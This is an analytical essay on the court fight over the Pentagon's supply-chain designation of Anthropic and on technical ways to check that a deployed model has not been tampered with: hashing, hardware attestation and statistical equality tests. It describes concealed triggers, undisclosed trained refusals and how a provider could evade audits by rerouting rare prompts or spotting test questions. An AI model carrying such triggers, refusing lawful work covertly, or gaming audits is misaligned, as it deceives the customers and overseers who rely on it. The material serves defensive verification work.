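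At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas said it made little difference whether the court considered the model DoW was using or the one it would need soon, because "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). An armed force can't keep its software at one version for years while its opponents update theirs. If it has to keep taking new versions, whoever trains them has a lasting influence over what it can do.

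This convincingly answers the back-door argument, but it shows only that Anthropic has influence, not that DoW would fail to notice how Anthropic used it. Each new version must first pass DoW's own tests. The majority didn't need to decide how good those tests are, because under its reading a restriction counts even when the supplier announces it.

Under section 4713, DoW therefore does not have to tell an update from sabotage before it excludes a supplier. It can treat an open policy and a hidden attack alike. This helps a department that struggles to tell the two apart, but a customer that wants to keep using a supplier's models still needs to know whether a change is an update or sabotage.

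### Judge Henderson's dissent and the case for rehearing

At the hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson told the lawyers, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," and called DoW's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios.

In her written dissent, Judge Henderson argued that the catch-all "or otherwise manipulate" should cover only intentionally subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. For example, a café's ban on "dogs, cats and other animals" would not be read to cover people, although people are animals. She contended that the majority had in effect removed the statute's references to hostile and deceptive conduct. According to the National Law Review, she also warned that the government could now designate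 any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even if they are lawful and the contractor applies them in good faith.

The word "maliciously" gives her argument considerable support. If manipulation requires no bad motive, an agency that can't show a supplier introduced an unwanted function maliciously can call the same act manipulation. It is then hard to see why Congress included the word.

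The text also gives some support to the majority's reading. "Extract data" appears in the same list with no mention of motive, although taking data from a customer's system is seldom innocent. In 2018 Congress also chose "manipulate" instead of copying "subvert" from the older statute, and "any person" instead of "an adversary". But "any person" identifies who may pose the risk, such as a disloyal American employee, and has little bearing on what that person must do. On the wording alone, the dissent's reading seems stronger, but the majority's is still reasonable.

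If Judge Henderson is right, disclosure matters again, because a supplier that tells DoW about a restriction before delivery isn't deceiving anyone. That supplier would fall outside the definition, however inconvenient the restriction is.

Anthropic's request for a rehearing stresses the danger to companies that refuse Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds an argument from legislative history, which includes material such as committee reports, hearings and floor statements. He observes that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, and argues that the legislative history points to different threats from the ones the judges found. He concedes that such evidence can't decide a case by itself, and many judges distrust it, but he sees signs that Supreme Court justices of different outlooks have become more willing to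 look beyond the text.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), criticises the ruling for widening the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and for adding to contractors' uncertainty. CCIA had joined other trade groups in a brief supporting Anthropic, so its criticism is no surprise, but lawyers who advise contractors read the decision similarly. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government may now be able to use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. That possibility makes it hard to accept the government's claim that the case raises no legal question of broad significance.

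Morse bases his prediction of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast. If the full court takes the case and adopts Judge Henderson's reading, DoW would need some reason to expect deception before it could rely on section 4713.

### Dependence as a risk without bad intent

DoW can also make its case without accusing Anthropic of anything. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, is the only outsider to file a brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. The day after Judge Lin's ruling, he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical AI system keeps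 control over lawful military uses of it. He agreed with her that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

Suppose an intelligence unit has forty analysts sorting intercepted messages, then starts using a model for the work and moves thirty of them elsewhere. Two years later, the supplier delivers a version that declines to process messages involving Americans. The supplier explained the change in advance and had decent reasons for it, but the unit no longer has enough people to do the work by hand. It is in much the same position as if an enemy had disabled the model, except that it had some warning.

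Thayer is right that this risk is real and can arise without malice or secrecy. But it exists with every supplier that trains its own successor models, including those that accepted DoW's "all lawful uses" terms. Those terms give DoW a promise, and perhaps a legal claim if the supplier breaks it, without changing what the supplier can technically do.

The risk is also a good reason to buy from another supplier, and nobody disputes that DoW may do so. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help DoW move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier. DoW replied that ordinary purchasing decisions would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, where another company chooses to build on Claude. That is a fair concern, but it is about who controls what contractors use and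 has little to do with telling an honest update from a dishonest one.

### One refusal with four possible causes

Suppose a military unit uses a model to rank vehicles in drone footage for an officer who decides which to strike. The unit installs a new version and asks for a ranking, and the model replies that it can't help with selecting targets. The refusal could have come about in at least four ways.

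The developer may have decided that the model should no longer rank targets, trained it not to, and disclosed the restriction in the release notes. In that case, whoever approved the version either did not read the notes or read them and accepted the loss of that capability.

The refusal may be an unintended side effect. The developer had trained the model to stop helping members of the public plan attacks, and nobody at the company had noticed that this training also made it refuse a lawful military request.

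An update could include an undisclosed restriction. For example, a team at the company might think that the model is too unreliable to rank targets, or that it is wrong for a machine to do so. The team might then train the model to refuse and leave this out of the release notes.

Or the model may contain a concealed trigger. For example, someone could have trained it to rank targets normally unless a request mentions a particular strait. The new version would then behave like the old one for months, until the unit was sent to that strait.

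| Cause | Did someone intend the refusal? | Did the developer tell the customer? | Did the developer know and stay silent? | Did the customer lose a function it needs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed restriction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unintended side effect | No | No | No | Yes |
| Undisclosed restriction | Yes, to limit how the customer uses the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concealed trigger | Yes, to make the model fail when the customer needs it | No | Yes, unless an insider or outsider planted it | Yes, when the trigger is present |

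The effect test doesn't distinguish between these cases, because in each one the unit asked for a ranking and didn't receive it. The test is useful to an officer who needs to know whether to rely on the model tonight, but not to an investigator.

If the disclosure test is whether the developer told the customer, only the announced restriction passes. If the test is whether the developer hid something it knew, the side effect passes too. The second version is fairer to the developer but harder to apply, because the customer has to find out what people at the company knew. Its result can also change over time. Once engineers discover a side effect and decide not to mention it, it becomes an undisclosed restriction, even though the weights haven't changed.

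The intent test separates the side effect from the other three, which someone brought about on purpose. It is also the only test that can separate the undisclosed restriction from the trigger when the company is responsible for both, since both are deliberate and hidden. The difference is whether someone wanted to limit what the model does or wanted it to fail the user at a bad moment. A narrow trigger suggests the worse motive but does not prove it. For example, a developer with strong political views might secretly train a model to refuse to help with one particular war, and its employees might sincerely believe that they were saving lives.

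The refusal could be worded identically in all four cases, so the model's output doesn't distinguish them. Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't settle the matter either, because it generates explanations the same way as any other text. It might cite a policy that does not exist or omit one that does. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the delivery notes, the training records, or the model's answers to many other requests.

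The courts have considered only something like the disclosed restriction, so applying their readings to the other cases requires inference. Under Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, the disclosed restriction and the side effect fall outside the definition, while a trigger planted by an adversary clearly falls within it. The undisclosed restriction is harder to classify because it is covert, but a developer trying to prevent mistaken killings is not obviously an adversary.

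Under Judge Henderson's reading of section 4713, the two hidden changes would probably count, since both involve deception. Under the majority's reading, the disclosed restriction counts as well. The side effect may not, because the majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains refusals deliberately, and it would be odd to say that someone manipulated a function by accident. So even the majority's reading does not depend only on effect. It also has the strange consequence that the definition covers a refusal DoW could have read about in advance but may not cover one that surprised everybody.

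DoW's remaining fear in the California case, that Anthropic might secretly alter a model to fit its own moral and policy judgments, closely matches the undisclosed restriction. Good motives should not excuse a developer that does this. If it knows the customer relies on a function and secretly removes that function, it has deliberately made the system fail its user and kept the user from preparing, which is sabotage in any sense that matters to an armed force. The same restriction, clearly stated before delivery, would be a policy the customer could accept or reject.

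### What the effect standard leaves out

If motive and openness are both irrelevant, it is hard to find a product with a built-in restriction that escapes the majority's definition, which seems to require only that the maker deliberately limited what the product does. The National Law Review notes that a company selling software by subscription can cut off a customer who stops paying, and so could "deny" the government its use. A commercial drone that will not take off near an airport would also seem to meet the definition, as would a program that stops working when more people log in than the licence allows. The National Law Review's other example needs no restriction at all, because an application developer could "manipulate" an application just by being able to send out updates.

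The best reply is that the definition was never meant to decide exclusion by itself. DoW must also find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security, give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, and defend its decision before the D.C. Circuit if the supplier challenges it. The majority was concerned with functions that DoW considers "contractually authorized and necessary". A unit that flies over desert loses nothing if its drone avoids civilian airports. On this view, the definition can cover the drone without doing harm, because DoW would have no grounds for excluding it.

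Model refusals are also harder to predict than licence limits. A software licence sets a numerical limit, so an administrator knows exactly when the program will stop. Nobody can write a complete list of what a large language model will refuse, and the list may change with each version. The majority mentioned DoW's uncertainty about whether Claude would perform. A court could use this uncertainty to support a narrower rule, under which a restriction counts only if the customer can't tell in advance when it will apply. That rule would exclude the drone and the licence but still cover many of the refusals that developers train into their models.

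This is a sensible way to narrow the standard, but it doesn't solve the problem for AI suppliers. Every large model has refusals that are hard to predict, and DoW has conceded that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. The narrower rule would cover Anthropic's competitors too, and DoW would still choose which suppliers to exclude. The other safeguards depend heavily on DoW's judgement of its own needs. The D.C. Circuit treated balancing the risks of new technology as part of the Secretary's responsibility, which suggests that judges will seldom overrule him.

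The effect standard is a reasonable rule for deciding what to buy, since a military customer may reject a model that won't do the job, whatever the developer's reasons. But it has little value for identifying sabotage, and it may even discourage the openness that would make sabotage easier to detect. A supplier that documents each trained refusal gives DoW material for a designation, whereas if it leaves the refusals out of its notes, DoW may have no evidence until the model declines a task.

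## Checking that the running model is the approved one

When a model starts refusing tasks or giving worse answers, an investigator can first check whether the machine is running the version the customer approved. If it isn't, someone changed something after approval, and the investigator can look into who had access. Otherwise, the cause lies in the approved version or in how people are using it. A customer that holds the model's files can check them directly, but one that rents the model over the internet usually has to judge which version is running from the model's answers.

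### Hashing and signing the files

SHA-256, a common way to compute a file's hash, produces 256 bits, which engineers usually write as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file, so the customer can treat two files as identical if their hashes match.

Before delivery, the developer computes a hash for every file in the release and signs the list of hashes with a private key that only it should hold. The customer uses the matching public key to confirm that the list came from the developer and that nobody altered it in transit. The customer then hashes the files it received and compares the results with the list. After testing and approving the version, the customer keeps its own record of the hashes. The serving software recomputes the hashes each time it loads the model and does not start if any differ from that record.

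The signature protects against an outsider who swaps the files in transit, but not against the developer or an employee who can use the signing key, because either could sign a sabotaged release. In a dispute with the developer, the customer's own record is more useful because it identifies the files the customer tested.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that a safety finding is useful later only if people can tell exactly which system it describes. They call a finding "bound" if its label always refers to the same configuration, and "unbound" if it doesn't. DoW's approval of a version of Claude is bound if DoW recorded the hashes of everything it tested. If the paperwork gives only a product name, nobody can later establish what DoW approved.

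The weights are only part of what the customer tested. Ristea and Mavroudis also count the standing instructions, the document search, the misuse classifiers, the settings, the hardware and the serving software. The table lists what a customer could record for the main components.

| Component | What to record at approval | A change that hashing only the main weights would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | A hash of every file, and a rule that the software may load no others | The software loads an extra adapter |
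| Standing instructions | A hash of the full text | Someone adds a sentence about one port |
| Safeguard classifiers | A hash of each classifier, and its blocking threshold | Someone lowers the threshold |
| Document search | A hash of the search software, and a log of who added which documents | Someone plants a false report, which the model then cites |
| Routing | A hash of the rules, and a list of the models they can select | Some prompts go to a smaller model |
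| Serving software | A hash of the program, and its settings for randomness, answer length and rounding | An engineer introduces a bug that cuts off long documents |

Some of these components change too often for anyone to approve every version. An intelligence unit may add documents every hour, so it has to control who can add them rather than approve each change. Operators also sometimes convert the weights before use, for example by rounding them so that they fit on cheaper chips. The converted files have different hashes, and the customer should run its tests on them rather than on the originals.

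Someone with administrator access could defeat a hash check by making the program that performs it always report a match, or by changing the weights in memory after the check. If the customer's own staff run the machines, ordinary controls on administrators may be enough. If a contractor or cloud company runs them, the customer may want evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the operator.

### Attestation by the hardware

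Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software and weights a machine has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the other software on the machine, including the operator's. AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that its design assumes the operator's control software is hostile. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that this software never has, and detects attempts to tamper with that memory.

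Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the general procedure. For a language model it could work like this:

1. The operator starts a virtual machine. The hardware hashes the initial contents of its memory, which include the operating system.
2. The operating system hashes the other files it opens, such as the serving software and the weights, and adds each hash to a log. A protected register keeps a running hash of the log, so anyone who removes an entry creates a mismatch.
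3. The customer sends a random number and asks for a report. The hardware signs the measurements and the random number with a key that only that chip should have. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report.
4. The customer checks the signature against certificates from the chip maker, and makes sure the maker has not revoked them.
5. The customer compares the measurements with the hashes it recorded at approval. If they match, it sends its prompts through an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

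The last step is straightforward for a customer that has received the files, because it can compute the expected hashes itself. A customer that rents a closed model has to get the hashes from the developer, and then learns only that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura). Imamura suggests running automatic audits inside a trusted environment and publishing the results with the hash of the audited code, so that outsiders can rely on the audit without seeing the code. The demonstration used a security scanner on a Python program, and fewer automatic audits would be available for weights. A developer could also run many audits and publish only the good results, so Imamura recommends that customers specify which audits they require.

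Attestation could have helped with DoW's original fear of live interference. If the machines running Claude Gov could produce attestation reports, DoW could compare them with hashes it had recorded itself to check that nobody had altered the model.

The method is harder to apply to OpenAI's agreement, under which the company updates its own classifiers, because every update would change the measurements. DoW could keep a list of acceptable hashes, but someone would have to add each new classifier to the list before OpenAI could use it, so OpenAI would lose some of the discretion it says it kept.

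Attestation still requires the customer to trust several parties. According to Asad and colleagues, a customer using AMD's system must trust AMD not to have built backdoors into the chip, to keep its root keys safe and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. The customer must also trust whoever physically holds the machine not to attack the hardware. The chip can't prevent the operator from switching off the virtual machine at any time.

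Researchers have since found attacks that undermine some of this trust. Two that Asad and colleagues cite, TEE.Fail and Battering RAM, let someone with physical access to a machine and specialised equipment break the protection. AMD does not promise that its design will stop such attacks, but *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that designs should account for physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. It extracts the root secret behind the signing keys, which would let an attacker forge reports.

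The risk these attacks pose to a customer depends on who has the machine. If it is in a military data centre, the developer would need an accomplice on site to attack it physically. If the developer runs the model in its own building, it has the hardware and as much time as it wants. Attestation is therefore weakest on the developer's own service, where the customer also has the fewest other ways to check the model. A customer can reduce the risk by requiring newer chips with current firmware and rejecting attestation reports from chip generations that researchers have broken.

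The slowdown seems manageable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small open model, Llama-3-8B, on a single Nvidia chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 3 per cent. With one request at a time, it fell by about 15 per cent. A frontier model spread over many chips might behave differently. The method also works only on certain chips, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips that Google and Amazon design.

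Cryptography could remove the need to trust the chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the operator proves mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient full system takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to process the prompt. Such systems also use a whole-number version of the model for the proof. The real model rounds differently, so an honest operator may sometimes be unable to produce a valid proof.

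*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lighter scheme that adds 0.97 per cent to the operator's running time on LLaMA2, an open model from 2023. The paper describes the scheme's resistance to tailored attacks as an improvement on earlier methods, which suggests a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

If a contractor runs the model and the customer has its own copy of the approved files, the customer can rerun some of the contractor's logged prompts and compare the answers. The customer needs the full prompts and the seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. Even then, the answers may not match exactly.

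The reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs billions of additions, and different chips and programs do them in different orders. When two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that word.

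Cai and colleagues compared the outputs of commercial services with those of their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They set the software to choose the most likely token every time, which removes deliberate randomness. Over 100 queries, the outputs never matched exactly.

One-word answers are more stable. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that with randomness turned off, repeated requests to the same provider always gave the same answer for 90.4 per cent of the combinations of model and question. The figure fell to 84.5 per cent when Bruckner pooled different providers of the same model.

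A customer therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a saboteur could hide some changes within that tolerance. The customer can tighten the tolerance by comparing the probabilities that the two copies assign to each token, because rounding usually changes these only slightly.

### Comparing answers with a statistical test

A defence contractor that builds a product on Anthropic's commercial service doesn't have the model's files and usually doesn't have an attestation report. It can save a set of answers when it approves the model, send the same prompts later and check whether the new answers seem to come from the same model. Individual answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed, so the contractor has to compare whole sets.

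Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. The test starts from the assumption that the reference model P and the service Q produce answers with the same probabilities. It rejects the assumption if the two sets differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. Their measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

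Here y and y′ are two answers from P, and z and z′ are two answers from Q, all to the same prompt. E is the average over many such answers, and k is a score for how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions where both answers have the same token. If P and Q are the same, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so the MMD is zero. With this simple score, the MMD can also be zero for two models that differ.

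Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The approved model answers "blue" 80 per cent of the time and "green" 20 per cent, while the service now gives each answer half the time. The score k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the approved model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the service with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. An answer from the approved model matches one from the service with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

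The contractor doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate the MMD from a sample. Suppose it has ten answers from each source, with eight blues from the approved model and five from the service. The estimate is about 0.09. To see whether chance could explain this, the contractor mixes all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the estimate, many times. About 35 per cent of these shuffles give a difference at least as large, so the result is weak evidence of a change. With 100 answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would give a difference that large.

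Gao and colleagues tested the method on open models with deliberate alterations, such as rounded weights and watermarks (statistical marks that identify a text as machine-written). With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it on unrelated text from Wikipedia. The test still detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the examples. This is encouraging for a customer because it suggests that even narrow training leaves traces in how a model handles unrelated text, although nobody in the experiment was trying to hide them.

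In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the paper discloses this and says the companies did not see the results before publication. The test doesn't show why the 11 differed. Some were probably using weights that had been rounded to save money, and none of the results suggests sabotage.

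### Tampering with only some of the answers

A provider is harder to catch if it sends only some prompts to a different model. If it does this for 20 per cent of prompts in the colour example, the share of "blue" falls only from 80 to 74 per cent. The MMD is proportional to the square of the difference, so it drops from 0.18 to 0.18 × 0.2² = 0.0072.

Cai and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They mixed answers from two large Llama models with answers from copies whose weights they had rounded to 8-bit integers. When the copies supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test detected the substitution about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate at which it would raise a false alarm if nothing had changed. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than a fifth of the time even when every answer came from the rounded copy.

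A saboteur may need to alter far fewer answers than that. Suppose someone reroutes only the prompts that mention a particular strait, and these make up one prompt in 10,000. An audit of 250 ordinary prompts has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including any of them. Cai and colleagues also describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends them to the genuine model. An auditor should therefore write new questions that resemble the customer's normal work.

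Token probabilities make a small change easier to see. In the colour example, the contractor would need about 400 answers from each source before a fall from 80 to 74 per cent stood out clearly from chance. If the service reported the probabilities behind each answer, the contractor could see from a single answer whether the model gave "blue" a probability of 80 per cent or 50 per cent.

Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the best evidence available from software alone, although they vary a little between chips and programs. To use them, the auditor needs a service that reports them and a trusted copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025, OpenAI's service reported probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Anthropic's reported none.

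### Two newer tests

Bruckner keeps the cost down by using prompts that need only very short answers, such as a random number, a favourite colour or a coin toss, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. The pattern of a model's answers to ten such tasks in the four languages serves as its fingerprint.

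Across 165 models, the full test had an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent, meaning that it can be set to wrongly reject 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accept the same share of impostors. The rate was 10.6 per cent with eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, which takes about 120 requests. But the impostors were other models, and a secretly altered copy of the same model would probably be harder to tell from the original. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before answering, which limits the test's use on some current systems.

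Bruckner then compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. Ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of comparisons between different models. Bruckner doesn't accuse these providers of fraud, because updated weights, permitted rounding or stored answers could explain the differences.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for honest differences in how providers run a model. It uses a trusted copy of the model to score how surprising each answer is. Honest changes of settings tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising, which may have come from another model, and flags the service if there are more than expected under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

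The company tried the test on 26 services it had classed as honest, and the false alarm rate was at most 0.069 for each. It then simulated providers that secretly answered 10 per cent of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test's power to detect this was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. This clearly improves on the earlier tests, which had no power against this kind of mixing in the company's own comparison.

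In the three remaining settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. For one deployment of that release, the test's power to detect the substitution in long answers never exceeded 0.07, even when the old release supplied a quarter of them. A saboteur who fine-tuned the approved weights might produce a model even closer to the approved one.

In 79 to 99 per cent of audits, the test also flagged a service that openly adds its own standing instructions. This is a false alarm for someone checking whether a provider is cheating on price, but a military customer would want to know about the added instructions.

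API-TAIL needs the weights, so a contractor renting Claude couldn't use it. DoW's files might not help if DoW has Claude Gov and the contractor uses the commercial edition. The contractor could still use Bruckner's test or the MMD test with answers it saved earlier, if it has good reason to think those answers came from the approved version.

### What a difference says about tampering

Ordinary maintenance makes all these results harder to interpret. Ristea and Mavroudis studied a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt, with the same settings, to six model names and collected 69,600 of these codes. Answers under each name carried between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code appeared in more than 18.8 per cent of any name's answers. Even names with a fixed date, which OpenAI presents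 as unchanging versions, had many codes.

The study shows that a provider can regard a model as unchanged while changing much of the hardware and software that runs it. It doesn't establish that the models behaved differently each time the code changed, because OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the code covers. A new code may reflect a different chip or a software patch that doesn't noticeably affect the answers.

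How much a detected difference should raise suspicion depends on how often untampered services also show one. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

odds of tampering after the test = odds before × P(difference if tampered) ÷ P(difference if not tampered)

As a rough illustration, suppose the customer starts with a 0.1 per cent probability of tampering, or odds of 1 to 999. Suppose also that the test flags 77 per cent of tampered services and 35 per cent of untampered ones, which is about the share of Llama services that Gao and colleagues flagged. A flag then multiplies the odds of tampering by 2.2, which raises the probability to about 0.2 per cent. The customer has learned that something changed, but almost nothing about whether anyone meant harm.

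A changed hash on a locked military network is more serious. Files there should change only when someone installs a new version, so there are few innocent explanations, mainly a damaged file or an unrecorded update. An investigator can check these in an afternoon by looking at the installation log and copying the approved files again. For a rented service, the investigator needs the provider's change log and has to trust it.

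A provider that wants to hide a change can also tune the new configuration until it gives the expected answers to the questions an auditor is likely to ask. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no method based on questions can catch a provider that has prepared for those questions. Such tests are therefore good for catching careless changes and cheap substitutes, but a pass is only weak evidence that a determined saboteur hasn't changed the model.

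If every hash agrees and the attestation is genuine, the customer knows that it is running the version it approved, but not that the version is sound. Asad and colleagues point out that attestation will correctly report the measurement of software that contains a backdoor without revealing the backdoor. If Anthropic delivered a poisoned version and DoW's tests missed it, DoW itself would record the hashes of the poisoned files, and every later check would confirm that those files were still in place.

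## Testing a new version against the old one

Matching hashes only confirm which version is running, so a customer has to look for harmful changes before it approves a version. The most direct way is to give the old and new versions the kind of work the model will do in service and compare their answers. This works well for finding common faults but poorly for rare ones, and it can mislead the customer if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

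### What DoW does before approval

Most public information about DoW's tests comes from Ramasamy's sworn declaration, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised. Each time Anthropic supplies a new model, DoW and outside cloud providers run security tests and their own evaluations. The evaluators write prompts that mimic real applications, then compare the model's answers with "model baselines" and with human answers. Anthropic only responds to DoW's feedback and requests, and does not perform or supervise the evaluation.

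The court's account doesn't include the number of prompts, the pass marks or the results. The baselines are also unclear, and could be the previous version of Claude, other companies' models or a fixed standard. Human answers help DoW decide whether a model is good enough to use, but DoW has to compare the new version with the previous one to learn what an update changed.

Claude has also passed other official checks that are easy to confuse with this one. In June 2025 the government cleared it for FedRAMP High and Impact Level 4 and 5 work, the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified information. Certification depends on how well a system protects data, so a model could be certified and still give terrible advice.

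DoW has a more specific rule for weapons. The January 2023 edition of its directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires regression testing after a software change, to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. A regression test repeats earlier tests on a new version to see whether anything has become worse. The directive doesn't apply to a model that only summarises reports for an analyst.

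DoW tested models more loosely when it began looking for replacements for Claude in March 2026. It asked 25 "power users" in five theatre commands, who already relied heavily on its AI tools, to try models from OpenAI, Google and others, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). A senior official said the models gave different answers to the same prompts, and that varying the prompts across models helped users get the best out of them. The official declined to share any measurements.

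Rewording the prompt for each model is sensible when testers are choosing a product, but it makes a change between versions hard to measure because they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the wording. A group of 25 testers is also unlikely to encounter a fault that affects one prompt in 10,000.

### How the government answered the point about testing

In the California case, the government had to explain why it feared sabotaged updates when DoW already tested every new model. Its briefs relied on the technology's inherent opacity rather than on evidence that the tests would miss something. Michael had also mentioned an audit of existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim that the audit had found any.

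The government's lawyer, James Harlow, developed the argument at a hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* on 30 July. According to Parloff's live notes (2026), Harlow said that DoW can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but can't inspect a frontier model that way. He argued that every update therefore gives Anthropic another opportunity to add a guardrail, which it may or may not disclose. Judge Lin asked whether drones were really so different, since any shipment could contain a software component that made them self-destruct. Harlow replied that models are much larger and more opaque than even traditional software.

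He was right that nobody can tell what a model's restrictions are by inspecting its weights. But an army also test-fires rifles before issuing them, and DoW can similarly test a model by prompting it. The government could have made the better argument that a rifle has one main job, whereas a model accepts an almost unlimited variety of inputs, and DoW can try only a tiny fraction of them. The court's account of the government's briefs doesn't include this argument.

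According to MeriTalk, the D.C. Circuit's majority worried that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. Testing would catch some failures of this kind more easily than others. If Anthropic trained a model to refuse all autonomous engagements, a few dozen simulated engagements would expose the restriction. If the model refused only in one unusual set of circumstances, DoW might test it for weeks without triggering a refusal.

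### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

To run a regression test, the customer assembles a fixed set of prompts that resemble its normal work. It runs them through the old and new versions with the same instructions, tools and settings. Graders then mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. The customer has to keep the prompts private so that the developer can't train the model to do well on them specifically.

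DoW has an advantage here because Anthropic can't see how it uses Claude and so can't easily copy its prompts. DoW loses part of this advantage whenever it reports a fault together with the prompt that exposed it. An honest developer would use the report to improve the model, and the next version might then do better on that prompt than on similar ones. DoW can avoid this by replacing each prompt it discloses with a new one.

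Graders should count errors and refusals separately. Suppose the old version answers 930 of 1,000 prompts correctly, gets 50 wrong and refuses 20. The new version also answers 930 correctly, but gets 40 wrong and refuses 30. The overall score hasn't changed, although refusals have risen by half.

The customer should count changed recommendations separately because many military questions have no agreed right answer. If the old version advised a commander to wait and the new one advises an attack, both answers might be defensible, but the customer can still record how often the advice changed and in which direction. It should also run the old version twice, because random word choice will change some recommendations even without an update. If the old version's two runs differ in 40 of 1,000 scenarios and the old and new versions differ in 45, the update has probably had little effect. But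 if most of the 45 changes are from waiting to attacking, the customer should look more closely.

The number of prompts needed depends on how small a change the customer wants to detect. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent. The usual formula for comparing two separate samples is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of prompts per version, and p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from p₁ to p₂. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.03, n is about 3,800.

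The customer can usually manage with fewer by giving both versions the same prompts and looking only at those on which they differ. Suppose it tries 1,100 prompts and gets these results:

| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 1,065 | 13 |
| Old version refuses | 2 | 20 |

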